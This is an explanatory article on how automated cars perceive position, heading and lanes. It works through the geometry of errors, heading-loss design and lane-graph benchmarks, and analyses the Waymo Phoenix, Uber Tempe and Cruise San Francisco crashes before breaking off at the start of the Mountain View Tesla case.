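# How reliably automated cars perceive direction and position: errors with lanes, signs and obstacles, and how they are found

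## How does an automated car work out where things are and which way they face?

An automated car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. To steer, the software needs a description of the road: what is nearby, how far away it is, which way each thing points and moves, where the lanes run, which way traffic may use them, and which signs apply to the car's own lane. Perception is the part of the system that turns sensor data into this description. It produces a new description many times a second, and some are wrong.

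These errors now matter in ordinary traffic. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs driverless taxis that have covered more than 200 million miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Millions of other cars have simpler systems that steer and brake while a driver watches, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a web page of the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

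### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual scale of automation comes from SAE International, an engineers' association, and runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes, describes a Level 1 system as one that helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system as one that can handle both at once. Both levels are called driver assistance, and the human must stay fully engaged in the driving. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is in this category, although FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving".

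From Level 3 upwards, the technology is called an automated driving system. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over while the system is within its limits, so the people on board are passengers. A Level 5 system would drive in all circumstances.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE, 2021), the international version of SAE's scale, applies levels of automation to features rather than whole cars. One car may have several features at different levels, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. The scale also defines roles regardless of what people do, so a driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. Who or what is responsible for catching a misreading therefore varies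 between cars. With driver assistance, a human is responsible for noticing that the car is drifting towards a parked van, while in a driverless taxi nobody on board is.

Levels 3 and 4 also depend on an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft of new UN rules, says a manufacturer must describe geographic limits, road types and their condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the car will meet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026 and that they require driving at least as good as a competent human's. A car whose domain excludes thick fog has to detect thick fog, so staying inside the domain also depends partly on perception.

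### What the sensors measure

For example, suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h on the right-hand side of a street. A cyclist is riding ahead of it, near the kerb. A van is parked beyond her, so she will soon have to swing out. Just past the van, a one-way side street joins from the right, with a no-entry sign at its mouth. Further on, a row of cones at some road works shifts the car's lane to the left, across the old painted line.

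A camera records colour and brightness, so it is the sensor that can show that a sign is a red disc with a white bar or that a traffic light is green. But each pixel gives only an object's direction, not its distance. A small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away, so software has to infer distance from apparent size, context or several views, and the estimate gets less accurate as distance increases.

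Lidar measures distance directly. It sends out a laser pulse and times the reflection:

distance = (speed of light × travel time) / 2

A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Waymo says sensors all around its cars send out millions of pulses. The reflections form a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of dots in which the van appears as a flat back and one side. Waymo describes lidar as having millimetre precision in an August 2026 post, but refers to centimetre-scale accuracy in Waymo (2026), a February post on its newest sensors. Neither post gives test data, so the centimetre figure is safer to use. The February post also notes that highly reflective signs can distort the point cloud around them, which matters on this street. Waymo says its redesigned lidar helps avoid the problem.

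Radar does the same with radio waves. It also measures speed, but only along the line of sight, because motion towards or away from the sensor shifts the frequency of the echo. If a cyclist rides directly away at 4 metres per second relative to the road, radar gives that speed once the software has allowed for the car's own. If she crosses at a right angle to the line of sight, her motion causes almost no shift. Radar produces a coarser picture than lidar, but it works in rain, fog and snow.

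Companies disagree about how many sensors a car needs. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views out to 500 metres; its older Jaguars have 29 cameras. Tesla relies on cameras alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software argues that better AI cannot make up for something the sensors never detected. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much a good set of cameras would miss.

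### One frame and one box per object

A camera records rows and columns of pixels, while a lidar measures angles and distances from its own housing. Waymo (2021) pointed out that these are very different types of data, and the car has to combine them into one coherent picture.

The common solution is a single coordinate frame that moves with the car, with one axis pointing forwards, one to the left and one up. For a lidar point the conversion is

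p_car = R · p_sensor + t

where p_sensor is the point as the lidar measured it, R is a rotation that accounts for the way the sensor points, and t is the sensor's place on the car. Engineers find R and t by calibration. Small mistakes in R grow with distance: one degree moves a point 50 metres ahead sideways by almost 0.9 metres, enough to put a parked van partly in the wrong lane. Timing matters too. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so the software must also correct for the moment at which each sensor took its measurement.

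Once the camera and lidar data share one coordinate frame, the software can find which pixel each lidar point falls on and attach the measured distance to that part of the image. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a newsletter article that draws on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive, calls this matching sensor fusion. It lets the system determine, for example, that an object that looks like a cyclist is 18 metres away.

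The usual output for each object is an upright box with a centre, length, width, height, heading and speed, a label such as "cyclist", and often a confidence score. On this street, the list might begin as follows.

| Object | Ahead | To the right | Length × width | Heading | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist | 18 m | 2.0 m | 1.8 × 0.6 m | 0° (same way as the car) | 4 m/s |
| Van | 35 m | 2.5 m | 5.5 × 2.0 m | 0° | 0 m/s |

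An object's heading is the angle at which its front points, seen from above. This can differ from its direction of motion. If the van starts to reverse, it moves towards the car but its heading stays at 0°. The box fills the same space when turned 180°, so the software has to work out which end is the front from details such as the lights and windscreen, or from how the object has been moving.

Boxes also oversimplify the shapes of objects, according to *Scene as Occupancy* (2023), which proposes dividing the space around the car into small cells, each labelled with what fills it. A ladder sticking out of the back of the van would then occupy its own cells, whereas a box would either leave the ladder out or expand to include it and a lot of empty air. Boxes suit lanes even less well, so systems describe lanes with lines, directions of travel and connections, often in a lane graph.

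### From the boxes to the steering

The classical design passes this information down a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of driving architectures, describes the stages and notes that one module passes boxes and trajectories to the next.

Tracking links boxes over time. If perception runs ten times a second, the cyclist moves about 0.4 metres between one set of boxes and the next, and the tracker must recognise the new box as the same cyclist. It can then estimate her speed from the change in position. Two boxes are not enough for this, because a position error of 0.2 metres over a tenth of a second changes the estimate by 2 metres per second, half her real speed. Trackers therefore average over several moments, which causes a short delay in detecting that she has braked or turned sharply.

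The prediction step estimates where each object may go. The cyclist might swing left around the van or stop behind it. Waymo describes a system that predicts many possible paths for each road user, accounting for the different ways cars, cyclists and pedestrians move. Planning then chooses the car's path and speed, for instance slowing to let the cyclist out. Finally, control turns the path into steering angle and braking force.

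Many systems also use a stored map. Before starting service in a new area, Waymo maps details such as lane markings, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks. Because satellite positioning can drop out, the car works out its position by matching its sensor data to this map, with help from wheel and motion sensors. The map also supplies facts that the sensors may miss, such as the direction of a one-way side street when a lorry hides the sign. But the map can be out of date. If cones shifted a lane this morning, last month's map still shows the lane where the old paint is. Waymo says that it updates its maps continuously and treats them as one input alongside the sensors, so the onboard software has to resolve any conflict between the two.

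### When one network does it all

In a chain of modules, an error in one can cause errors in the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the standard example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path, which may lead to a collision. Each module also receives only what the previous one passes on. If the data format for a cyclist has no field for a glance over the shoulder, the prediction module can't use that glance to predict what the cyclist will do.

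End-to-end networks are an answer to this. The early ones, ALVINN and later NVIDIA's DAVE-2, turned sensor input directly into driving commands. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recounts that they struggled with rare situations. Later designs brought the intermediate stages of perception, prediction and planning back inside the network, where they learn together. In training, the system compares the network's proposed driving with what happened in a recording, then passes the error back through planning and prediction to perception, adjusting all three.

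*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, since many systems described that way still produce object lists or maps while planning a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system, which is trained end to end but keeps objects and pieces of the road layout as explicit outputs so that other software can check them. The system uses a fast component to fuse the sensor data and a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to help with unusual scenes. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow and too weak in spatial awareness to drive by themselves.

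Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, present their systems as simpler and more unified. Tesla's head of AI, quoted in Understanding AI, concedes that modules were much easier to debug, but says that writing human values into code proved very hard. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more readily to new cities. Waymo replies that a company must be able to prove its system is safe, which is difficult with a black box. Each firm is defending its own product, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo because of its head start. Understanding AI suspects that the designs are more alike than the marketing implies, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" whose function is unclear.

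Errors of direction and position are easier to trace when engineers can inspect what the car detected. A single network that misses traffic cones will steer into them, just as a modular system would. But in a modular system, or a hybrid like Waymo's, an engineer can open the list of detected objects and see that the cones are missing. Without that list, the engineer has to infer the error from the car's path.

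### Five kinds of misreading

Misreadings of direction and position fall into five kinds, and the street has an example of each.

1. Wrong position or distance. The system places the van half a metre too far to the right, and the gap beside it looks wider than it is. A complete miss belongs here too, since it amounts to describing an occupied stretch of road as empty.
2. Wrong heading or motion. The van's box comes out turned end for end, so a parked vehicle facing away looks like one facing the car and about to pull out towards it.
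3. Wrong direction or boundary of a lane. At the road works the system follows the old painted line instead of the cones. Or it takes the oncoming lane for a second lane in its own direction.
4. Wrong meaning of a directional sign. The system finds the no-entry sign, in the right place, and classifies it as a speed limit. Mistaking a "keep left" arrow for "keep right" is the same sort of error.
5. A sign or signal assigned to the wrong lane. The system reads the no-entry sign correctly but applies it to the main road, and the car stops for no reason. At a junction, the equivalent is to drive straight on because the left-turn lane has a green arrow.

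The last two are easy to confuse because the car may do the same thing in both cases, but they need different remedies. Training on more pictures of signs may help a system tell one sign from another, but it will not help the system work out which lane a sign applies to.

### Why a wrong manoeuvre does not prove a perception error

At least five different faults could make the car drive straight on at the road works, into the strip behind the cones, although a bystander would conclude that it had failed to see them.

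| Fault | What went wrong | What the car's records would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | The system missed the cones or misplaced them | Cones in the camera images, but absent or shifted in the object list |
| Map | The stored lane was out of date, and the software gave it more weight than the cones | Cones in the right place, lane in the old one |
| Prediction | The system wrongly forecast that the cyclist would block the shifted lane | Correct boxes, wrong forecast |
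| Planning | The software rated hitting cones as better than braking hard | Correct boxes, lanes and forecasts, bad choice of path |
| Remote assistance | A member of staff suggested a path through the strip | A message from outside shortly before the manoeuvre |

Remote assistance means that people outside the car answer its questions or suggest a path, while remote driving means that such a person steers it. SAE added both terms to its scale in the 2021 edition, and an interviewee in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) ranks this among the more important changes. With driver assistance, the human at the wheel may also have been the one steering at the time.

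Faults can also combine. An outdated map does little harm if the car detects the cones and its software gives priority to the newer evidence, so a car that ends up behind the cones may have had both a bad map and a bad detection. A good manoeuvre doesn't prove that the car perceived its surroundings correctly. If the system places the van half a metre too far to the left, the car will give it extra room and appear to be driving carefully.

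Investigators can separate the causes by replaying the drive with the suspect part corrected. If the software is given the true positions of the cones and still plans a path through them, perception was not the whole problem. This test requires the car's internal records, because a bystander's video is not enough. It also requires software that produces a list of detected objects, so that their positions can be corrected.

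## How does an error of heading or position lead to a collision?

An automated car plans for where things will be in a second or two, so it projects each object's bounding box forward in time. An error in the box grows with the projection. Simple geometry is enough to work out how large the error becomes and whether the car can still stop.

### Ten degrees, two seconds later

Suppose another car is moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the software has its heading wrong by 10 degrees. The simplest forecast assumes that a vehicle keeps going the way it points, so the forecast drifts off to one side:

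sideways error = speed × time × sin(heading error)

If an automated car misjudges the heading of a car moving at 10 m/s by 10 degrees, its prediction of that car's position 2 seconds later will be off to the side by 10 × 2 × sin 10°, or about 3.5 metres, which is nearly the width of a lane. A car staying in the next lane can then seem to be cutting in, so the automated car brakes unnecessarily. If the error is in the other direction, a car that is cutting in can seem to be staying in its lane. For the cyclist riding at 4 m/s in the earlier example, the same 10 degrees gives an error of 1.4 metres, roughly the difference between keeping to the kerb and swinging out around the van.

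Most prediction software uses more than the heading. Once the tracker has followed a moving vehicle for a second or so, it has also measured the direction of motion, which can outweigh a bad heading. Heading errors matter most when the vehicle has only just come into view or is standing still, because the tracker then has no measured motion to use.

A reversed heading is worse. If two cars 90 metres apart drive towards each other at 15 m/s (54 km/h) each, the gap closes at 30 m/s and they meet in 3 seconds. If the software in one car reverses the heading of the other car's box and assumes that the car is driving forwards, it calculates a closing speed of 15 − 15 = 0. It then predicts that the gap will stay at 90 metres, so overtaking a parked van would look safe.

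The software should soon correct this mistake, because the real gap shrinks by 3 metres every tenth of a second and radar measures the closing speed directly. But a stationary car has no motion to show which way it faces. If the software mistakes its back for its front, the forecast of its path will be wrong from the moment it pulls out.

### Distance from a single camera

A camera on its own can estimate distance from apparent size:

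distance = focal length × object height / image height

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 100 metres away is 30 pixels high in the image. If the software measures its height as 28 pixels, it estimates the distance as 107 metres, and if it measures 32 pixels, it estimates 94 metres.

| True distance | Image height | Estimate if 2 pixels too small | Estimate if 2 pixels too large |
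| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 150 px | 20.3 m | 19.7 m |
| 50 m | 60 px | 51.7 m | 48.4 m |
| 100 m | 30 px | 107.1 m | 93.8 m |
| 150 m | 20 px | 166.7 m | 136.4 m |

The error in estimated distance grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it shrinks quickly as the car approaches. Speed estimates are affected more than position estimates. If an object's measured height drops from 30 pixels to 28 between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the object seems to have jumped 7 metres, at about 70 m/s, until the tracker averages out the error.

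If the software assumes the wrong height for an object, its distance estimate stays wrong by the same proportion as the car approaches. For example, if it mistakes a 1.1-metre child for a 1.7-metre adult, it estimates a distance of 46 metres when the child is 30 metres away, and 23 metres when the child is 15 metres away. Real systems have other cues, such as the point where the feet meet the road or the views from several cameras, and lidar avoids the problem.

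### How much error the brakes can absorb

Whether such errors matter depends on how much road the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The table below assumes hard braking at 7 m/s² and compares an assumed software reaction time of 0.5 seconds with a human reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The human figure comes from a crash analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published by General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise (2024). According to that analysis, most drivers respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead within 1.5 seconds.

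| Speed | Reaction 0.5 s | Reaction 1.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 35 m |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | 56 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 97 m |

In town, an error of two pixels hardly matters, because at 21 metres it shifts the distance estimate by about 30 centimetres. At 100 km/h, the car has to decide at 69 metres or more, where the same error shifts the estimate by more than 3 metres. Mistaking a child for an adult is dangerous at any speed.

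If the car begins to brake too late by some distance, its speed on impact is

impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × missing distance)

A car that has one metre too little to stop hits the obstacle at 13 km/h. If it is 5 metres short, it hits at 30 km/h, and if it is 10 metres short, at 43 km/h. These impact speeds don't depend on the car's original speed, as long as it starts braking before the impact. At 50 km/h the car covers 5 metres in 0.36 seconds, so a delay of four frames at ten frames a second is enough to turn a stop just short of a pedestrian into a 30 km/h collision.

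A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with impact speed, in part because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. A car has 2.8 times as much energy at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. In one of the two pedestrian cases below, the automated car hit a woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene. In the other, the automated car was travelling at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the woman survived with severe injuries, although another car had hit her first. Age and the way a person falls also affect the outcome, so two cases are not enough to establish the risk at each speed.

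### Why networks confuse front and back

Sensors often miss the details that distinguish a vehicle's front from its back. Lidar may return only a few dozen points from a distant van, all from a flat surface that could be either end. Buses and trailers are nearly symmetrical even close up. A camera can distinguish front from back by the colour of the lights if they cover enough pixels in the image.

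Networks can also have trouble learning headings because angles start again at 0° after a full turn. A network is trained to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. Headings of 359° and 1° are only two degrees apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 358, so a simple loss would be very large for a nearly perfect answer. One remedy is to have the network output the sine and cosine of the angle, which hardly change between 359° and 1°. *Robust mouse tracking in complex environments using neural networks* describes this method for estimating the direction of a laboratory mouse's head.

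A half-turn is harder to deal with. VoxelNet, an early lidar detector, predicted the angle directly, so a box turned by 180 degrees received a large penalty even though it covered exactly the right patch of road. The designers of *SECOND*, a later lidar detector, replaced this with a loss based on the sine of the error:

loss = SmoothL1(sin(predicted angle − true angle))

SmoothL1 is a standard penalty that is zero for a zero error and grows with the size of the error. This loss applies it to the sine of the heading error, which rises from 0.17 at 10 degrees to 1 at 90 degrees, then falls to 0.17 at 170 degrees and zero at 180 degrees. A network that predicts the heading exactly backwards therefore receives no penalty from this loss.

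The designers deliberately made the loss treat opposite directions alike, because they wanted it to reflect how well the boxes overlap. To tell the two directions apart, they added a separate direction classifier with its own loss. *PSANet*, another lidar detector, also pairs a sine difference with a direction loss.

The separate output solves the training problem, but it can be wrong even when the angle is accurate. If the angle is right to within one degree but the classifier picks the wrong end of a van as the front, the detector reports the van as facing the wrong way, with a heading error of about 179 degrees.

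The sine loss is also weak around 90 degrees, where it peaks and is almost flat. A small change in the angle barely changes the loss there, so training gets little guidance on which way to turn the box. *MDS-Net*, which describes a single-camera detector, uses a different angle loss and reports that the angles settled faster in training. The new loss also scored 3.07 points higher than SECOND's on a measure of heading similarity for objects of moderate difficulty. But it favours consistent angles and good overlap over determining direction in hard cases, so the gain does not show that it cured front-back confusion.

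### Why a lasting error is worse than a flicker

If a detector reversed a van's heading in 5% of frames at random, the chance of five reversals in a row would be about 3 in 10 million, so a tracker could ignore an occasional bad frame. Averaging over nine frames also reduces a typical random position error from 1 metre to about 33 centimetres.

Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, though. The van has the same shape, angle and lighting in each frame, so whatever caused the network's error in the first is probably still there in the ninth. If all nine boxes are 1 metre too far to the right, their average will be too. The tracker may even assign that position more confidence, because the measurements agree.

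At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres during a second and a half of bad frames, which is the whole distance it needs to stop. Braking at the first sign of trouble would cause a sudden stop at every flicker. Waiting for confirmation avoids these false alarms but leaves less distance to stop.

### Phoenix, 2023: two cars hit the same pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck drove straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and touched the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, the relative speeds were low and nobody was hurt.

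Waymo later filed a safety recall (24E-013), a manufacturer's formal notice of a defect and its remedy. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle was steered well to one side. On a pickup facing backwards, those would be the front wheels. The turned wheels kept the pickup rolling at an angle, so it never lined up behind the tow truck.

The filing attributes the contacts to a wrong prediction of the pickup's future motion but has no entry for the cause. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles led to the wrong prediction. Neither document gives the angle or the predicted path. If the angle was 20 degrees and the speed 10 m/s, a forecast along the pickup's own axis would have placed it almost 7 metres to the side after 2 seconds. A forecast that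 the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck would also have wrongly shown the lane as clear.

According to Waymo, the prediction stage failed. The published documents do not show whether perception had the pickup's position and heading correct throughout or mistook its rear for its front.

The second contact happened because both cars ran the same software and met the same odd vehicle, so the second repeated the first one's mistake. Waymo calls such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare, which may well be true, but several of its cars can still meet the same tow truck while it is on the road. The company updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. Cruise had also had trouble with vehicles that bend or trail, and had issued a safety recall for software that could mispredict buses and tractor trailers, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *ADS Software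 Error May Cause Crash*.

### Tempe, 2018: a changing label and a lost history

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to reconstruct what followed. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

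| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the lane to the left |
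| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software's forecast of an object's path depended on the object's label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was moving steadily sideways. But whenever her label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. This happened several times in four seconds, so the software never forecast that she would cross the road.

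Flicker is normally the milder kind of error, but here each change of label discarded the evidence that could have corrected the forecast. The software could predict a pedestrian's path from her observed speed, even away from a crosswalk, but only while it classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB notes that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

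At 45 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 29 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in just over 1.4 seconds without braking. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer past on her right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

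Even then the car did not brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and begin to slow gently. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. By the formula above, if the car had braked fully and instantly when it detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39 mph.

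The operator was the last safeguard, but she had been looking down for about five seconds while her phone streamed a television programme. The NTSB's final report concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the system was driving.

Classification, which is part of perception, failed first. Prediction then failed because a rule discarded the object's history, and the planning software withheld the brakes. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changes, and removed the one-second delay. When Uber replayed the sensor data through the newer version, the software classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This was Uber's own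 simulation, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the tracking fix achieved alone.

### San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian in the wrong place

In the third case, the most damaging error of position came at the moment of impact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about 6 metres.

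According to Exponent's analysis, the software tried to locate the impact using the last known position of the object the car had hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect little of her except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track put her at the side of the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

This changed what the car did next. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but the stored map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the spot. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off to find a better one. It reached 7.7 mph before the dragging disturbed the rotation of its wheels enough to trigger another stop. Her feet and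 lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

In the last seconds before impact, the car's perception system had lost track of both the pedestrian's label and her position. The changing label was central to the Tempe crash, but Cruise's published analysis rules it out as a cause of the dragging here, because the software responded to every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person. The wrong position caused the dragging, and the map error contributed. Remote staff did not cause it either, because they connected to the car only after it had begun to move.

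Whether the car could have avoided the initial impact is disputed. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the software had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in the lane. It sent the command 0.25 seconds before contact. The analysis concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

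Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he points out that the car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute and had accelerated while she was crossing its lane. About 4.8 seconds before impact, its forecasts were already consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but the software did not account for that possibility when it planned its path. Two seconds before impact, it stopped tracking her, although the Nissan had hit her less than a second earlier in full view of a camera.

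Simple arithmetic supports Koopman. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph and had about 23 metres to go. It could have stopped in that distance by decelerating at only 1.3 m/s², far more gently than in emergency braking. Exponent's pessimistic conclusion may rest on assumptions in the parts of its analysis that Cruise blacked out before publication. But if the car had slowed down when the Nissan hit her, it would not have needed to react in a fraction of a second later. The main failure was therefore in prediction and planning before the Cruise car hit her, made worse by lost tracking, and in perception afterwards.

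Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this fault could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles, so Cruise should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions by then, but it had already had one. The safety recall (23E-086; NHTSA, 2023) covered 950 units. Cruise said that with its new software the car would have stayed where it was after the first stop.

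## Why do automated cars enter oncoming, closed or wrong lanes?

An automated car can detect every vehicle around it correctly and still drive on the wrong side of the road, because object detection does not show which way traffic may travel in a lane or where the lane leads after a junction. For that, the car needs a lane graph, which records each lane's direction and connections. Some systems load the graph from a high-definition map, which stores the positions of lanes and signs to within centimetres or decimetres. Others build it from camera images while driving, and many combine both methods.

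### How software builds a lane graph

Automated cars typically represent a lane by its centre line, which runs down the middle of the lane. This line isn't painted on the road, so a neural network has to infer it from lane markings, kerbs, parked cars and other traffic. In a typical design, the network merges the images from all the cameras into one view from above, then outputs a set of candidate lanes, each with a list of points and a confidence score.

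The order of a lane's points gives its direction of travel. Points listed at 0, 10 and 20 metres ahead of the car describe a lane that leads away from it, while the same points in reverse order describe a lane of oncoming traffic. Both lists cover the same stretch of road, so the network needs other clues to choose between them. In the United States, a yellow line separates opposing traffic and a white line separates lanes that run the same way, but many countries use white for both. Road arrows and the direction other cars face also help, but an empty, unmarked street at night provides few clues.

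In the last step, the network connects the lanes. For N candidate lanes, it fills in an N × N table, where entry (i, j) is the estimated probability that a car can drive from the end of lane i into the start of lane j. Fifty candidates give 2,500 possible links, almost none of them real. Lane markings usually stop at the edge of a junction, so the network also has to infer the unmarked turning paths across it and treat each as a short lane.

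A stored map contains the same structure, but its makers have more time. They can combine recordings from several drives, run slower software on them and have people check the directions and links.

### What one wrong link does

Suppose a car is heading north in a country where people drive on the right, and is about to turn left into a two-way street. The correct lane graph has four relevant lanes.

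| Lane | Starts | Ends | Leads into |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, left-turn lane | South of the junction | At the junction | B |
| B, turning path | At the end of A | West side of the junction | C |
| C, westbound lane | West side of the junction | Next junction to the west | Lanes further west |
| D, eastbound lane | Next junction to the west | West side of the junction | Paths across the junction |

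Lane D carries oncoming traffic and is closer to the turning car than lane C. If the car is aiming for lane C and its path is one lane width (about 3.5 metres) too short, it ends up in lane D.

If the network links lane B to lane D instead of lane C, the planner receives a route into oncoming traffic. A simple check can catch this error if D's direction is correct, because a valid link joins the end of one lane to the start of another, and D starts a whole block away from the end of B. But if the network has also reversed D, D appears to start at the junction, and the false link passes the check.

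The rest of the system may then work correctly. The detection boxes are accurate and the planner follows the lane it was given, but that lane is on the wrong side of the road. If the car is doing 30 km/h and an oncoming car is doing 50 km/h, they close a gap of 60 metres in 2.7 seconds. The automated car may well brake, but it will then be standing in the other car's lane. On an empty street, the mistake can go unnoticed because there is no oncoming car to reveal it.

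### How well networks find lanes and links

OpenLane-V2, a benchmark that researchers led by a group at Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2023, tests this task. A model receives images from the cameras around a car and has to find the centre lines, find the traffic lights and signs, link lanes to each other, and link each light or sign to the lanes it governs. The overall score combines four marks:

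overall = ¼ × (lanes + signs + √lane links + √sign links)

The benchmark uses the Fréchet distance to decide whether a predicted centre line matches a real one. If a person walks along one line and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. It depends on direction, so a prediction that covers a straight 40-metre lane exactly but runs the wrong way has a Fréchet distance of 40 metres. The benchmark averages the results for limits of 1, 2 and 3 metres, so it counts a reversed lane like this as a miss.

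A predicted lane that runs into oncoming traffic lowers a model's score only about as much as one drawn 4 metres too far to the side. The loosest limit on position error, 3 metres, is also generous, since it is most of a lane's width.

TopoNet, an early model for the task, and TopoLogic, which followed in 2024, published these scores out of 100 on the main one of the benchmark's two sets of recordings:

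| Model | Lanes | Signs and lights | Lane links | Sign links | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopoNet | 28.6 | 48.6 | 10.9 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| TopoLogic | 29.9 | 47.2 | 23.9 | 25.4 | 44.1 |

Taking square roots raises these models' overall scores. TopoNet's 10.9 for lane links counts as 33 in the total, and without the roots its overall score would be 28. TopoLogic more than doubled TopoNet's score for lane links, though it was barely better at finding lanes. The gain came partly from measuring the distance between the end of one lane and the start of the next, much like the check described above. TopoPoint, a model from 2025, detects the end points of lanes separately so that connected lanes meet properly. Its reported overall score is 48.8.

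These low scores on OpenLane-V2 show that connecting lanes from images is hard, but not how often cars on the road get it wrong. The benchmark ranks research models rather than the systems in Teslas or Waymos. It covers lanes up to 50 metres ahead of and behind the car and 25 metres to either side, including many that the car would never use on its route, and a model that misses a lane also misses all its links to other lanes. A real car can also combine many views as it drives through a scene.

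### Mountain View, 2018: a gap that looked like a lane

Older driver-assistance systems had no full lane graph and mostly followed the painted lines. This contributed to the death of Walter Huang on 23 March 2018, when he was using Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X on US Route 101 in Mountain View, California. Ahead of him, a gore separated the main road from an exit on the left. A gore is a triangle of asphalt where nobody should drive, and this one widened towards a concrete barrier.

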